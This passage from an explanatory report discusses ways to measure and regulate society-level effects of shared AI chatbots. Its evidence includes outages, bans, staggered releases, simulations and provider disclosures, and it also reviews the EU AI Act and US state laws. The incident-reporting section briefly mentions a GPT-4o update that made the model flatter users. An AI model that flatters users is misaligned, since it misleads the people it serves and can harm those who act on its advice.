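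The same physicians' other patients showed no change compared with patients of physicians in the second group, so the physicians don't seem to have altered their general practice. But only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so fewer than one in ten of these physicians' patients arrived with its advice. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the finding to that level of exposure. A physician who hears the same advice from most patients, every day for years, might well respond differently. Testing this would require an experiment that includes some groups with very high use.

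### Chains and small networks

In the laboratory, researchers can create whole groups and choose their members. They can use transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the one before, to test whether an influence outlasts its source, as Brinkmann and colleagues' machine-taught strategy did. They can use experimental networks to test how an AI's effect depends on its position in the network, as with the stingy bot.

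The independent unit here is the group, so Brinkmann and colleagues' 1,155 players, for example, amount to only 30 observations.

These experiments can mislead because the researchers choose how information passes between participants. In Li and colleagues' word-guessing game, the software scored every guess and passed only the best one to the next player, without saying whether a person or an AI had made it. Outside the laboratory, nobody scores most ideas, and people may treat an idea differently if they think it came from an AI. Participants in the experiments also can't leave the group or look elsewhere for information, and the AI usually stays the same throughout.

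### Bans, outages and staggered releases

Sometimes a whole population gains or loses access to an AI for reasons that have little to do with how people were using it. Researchers can then compare that population with another, or with itself a few days earlier. Because everyone's access changes together, these natural experiments can also capture effects on non-users.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. It notes that this estimate includes people whom the ban didn't affect, so the effect on those who lost access was probably larger. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that less experienced programmers produced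 more and better work for a short time, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The difference between these findings suggests that the results depend a lot on whose work researchers count and how they count it.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages with trading in the same minutes of the previous five trading days. The outages all fell during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades while ChatGPT was down. Share prices also moved together less, with the strongest common pattern explaining 11.4% of their movements across the market, compared with 17.0% at normal times. The paper concludes that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade alike, which none of them could notice from their own results.

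This is some of the best evidence of a society-level effect from ordinary use, but the link to ChatGPT's advice is indirect. He had no records of what people asked or which accounts traded, and professional investors lost access at the same times. In a separate study described by Singapore Management University, outages reduced trading volume by roughly 10%. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has cited that study as an example of how to measure AI's effect on volatility.

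Researchers will have more outages to study. The number of days with severe disruption at four major AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But on 39 of those 51 days, only Claude had severe disruption, so its users could switch to another chatbot.

Bans and outages share a deeper weakness, because taking a tool away doesn't reverse the effects of having had it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-standing users stopped for a week, their fluency would barely change, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, programmers who lose a chatbot for four weeks keep whatever it taught them and don't regain skills that faded over two years.

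A staggered release avoids this problem because it adds the AI instead of removing it. Change.org, a petition website, launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in the four countries.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
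|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | About a third | −2.5 points (not statistically significant) |

Independent raters found that petitions written with access to the AI tool were better written and more persuasive. Researchers studying only individual users with an AI system would have stopped there and reported a success. But petitions compete for the same readers, so making all of them more persuasive may not attract more supporters overall.

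The 42,111 petitions in those eleven weeks came from only four countries, so an event that affected Australia alone could distort the comparison. Corpus and colleagues reduced this risk by adding New Zealand and India as comparisons, and the results were consistent. Eleven weeks was too short to show whether readers would eventually lose interest in petitions altogether.

### Simulated societies

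Only simulation can run the same society twice, once with a shared AI and once without. It can also span generations and include retraining. The Rogers simulations did all of this and produced ideas that researchers can test, such as the value of checking an AI's answers. But *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may rule out surprises in advance.

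Simulations can now use language models to play people, which makes the simulations look more realistic than they are. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) built a simulated social platform on which language models played both the humans and the bots. They were testing a statistical method for estimating how humans would fare if everyone on a platform received some treatment, when nobody knows which accounts are human. A simulation suits this test because the researchers know the true answer and can check the method against it. The same simulation would be a poor way to find out whether AI makes people more alike, because the simulated people would all come from models that already resemble each other.

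Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend the approach of climate science, which also has only one world to study. Climate scientists measure small processes in experiments, put them into models and test the models against observations. For shared AI, researchers could measure how much less people learn for themselves when a chatbot is available, then check whether a model using that number predicts what happens to public forums.

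### What would an outsider need to track?

Some effects will appear only after release, so somebody has to keep measuring. Four quantities recur in the models and experiments.

| What to track | What outsiders can measure | What only the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of outputs | Answers to a fixed set of questions, asked many times | The answers that real users received, and how much of them they kept |
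| Shared errors | Whether different models fail on the same test questions | Which wrong answers reached many users |
| Fresh human contributions | New public posts, with a rough estimate of how many are AI-written | What went into the training data, and how much of it came from AI |
| Reliance by group | Surveys | How often each account asks, and about what |

Outsiders could start on the second column now. By asking a fixed set of questions every month, they could detect when an update made answers more uniform. The third column matters more for the loop between people and AI. Pedreschi and colleagues write that researchers need to follow what a system recommended, how people reacted and how the company then retrained it, over several rounds. Researchers don't currently know how often platforms retrain on their users' choices.

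Developers publish some figures about their whole user base. OpenAI gives weekly user counts and reports that about 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT, as Chen and colleagues note. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by task and occupation. The most detailed example on well-being is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for which OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. The project also included a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day experiment with 981 people.

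These publications cover what people use AI for in detail, and how it affects them in less detail. They don't report how similar the answers to different users are, or how much of a new model's training text came from the previous model. The 28-day experiment measured participants' loneliness, but not the effect on their friends if participants phoned them less. However, the automated classifications show that a provider could calculate such figures for millions of conversations and publish only the totals.

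### Does the law cover society-level effects?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the most advanced models carry extra duties concerning "systemic risk". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three features:

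- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model.

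"Reach" and "society as a whole" seem to describe a billion people sharing one adviser. The obstacle is the requirement that the risk come from advanced capabilities, because less capable models can also affect society. Cover letters lost much of their value because of models that are now far behind the frontier, and a mediocre chatbot with a billion users could make users' work more alike than a brilliant one with a thousand. A regulator could argue that people rely on a model so heavily only because it is among the best, but a provider could reply that the harm comes from the model's popularity rather than its capability.

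The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how providers can meet these duties. According to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which included OpenAI's o3 when the Code appeared. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may influence what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

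Every provider that signs has to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Knowledge collapse and homogenisation do not fit well under any of these, because they can occur without an attacker or manipulator. Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, using evidence such as past incidents, monitoring after release and information about similar models. They should consider growth in adoption, and wider user access is one of the suggested triggers for a new evaluation.

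The Code can therefore cover society-level effects, but mostly if a provider decides that it does. Each provider also assesses its own model, so if three companies' models share a blind spot, each company could reasonably conclude that its own model adds little to the problem.

Incident reporting doesn't fill the gap. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users might qualify if it seriously harmed someone's health, but the definition wouldn't cover everyone's essays becoming more alike over a year.

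American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This leaves out harm that builds up across millions of individually harmless conversations, because there is no single incident to report.

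### Should regulators act at this level?

The main argument for regulating society-level effects is that nobody but a regulator has enough reason to prevent the harms. They are externalities, so users won't prevent them, and a developer that restricts its own chatbot mostly loses customers to competitors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that existing frameworks offer only limited tools for assessing such aggregate harms, and warn that weakened institutions would be less able to govern AI later. Waiting for proof could also do lasting harm, because a community of experts that has dispersed may not come back even if the chatbot's behavior later improves or a regulator acts.

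The best argument against regulating these effects is that regulators don't yet know which rules would help. For example, giving a minority extra weight in training can help or harm depending on how segregated the society is. Forcing employers to use different hiring models could push some of them towards less accurate ones. Another danger is that a regulator that set targets for the variety of a chatbot's political opinions would also be deciding which opinions count.

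Work on one safety risk can also take regulators' attention away from others. In comments on the Code's first draft, *EU AI Act*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected that effort spent on the draft's chosen risk categories would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence. It also objected that looking only at the model ignores the context in which people use it. The final Code does direct providers to consider the software around the model. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons could make the opposite objection, that auditing essays for similarity would take staff away from preventing a catastrophe.

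These objections are strong against rules about what a chatbot may say, but much weaker against rules about measurement. Publishing totals on retraining, shared errors and the variety of answers would not require anyone to decide how much variety is best. It would have some drawbacks, since training data are commercially valuable and detailed usage figures could expose small groups of users.

Regulators could also ask developers to release features in ways that make their effects easier to measure. Developers often launch a feature in a few countries first, as Change.org did. If they divided the market into 100 regions and released the feature to them in random order, researchers could compare 100 communities instead of four, and the delay would be no longer than many companies already accept.
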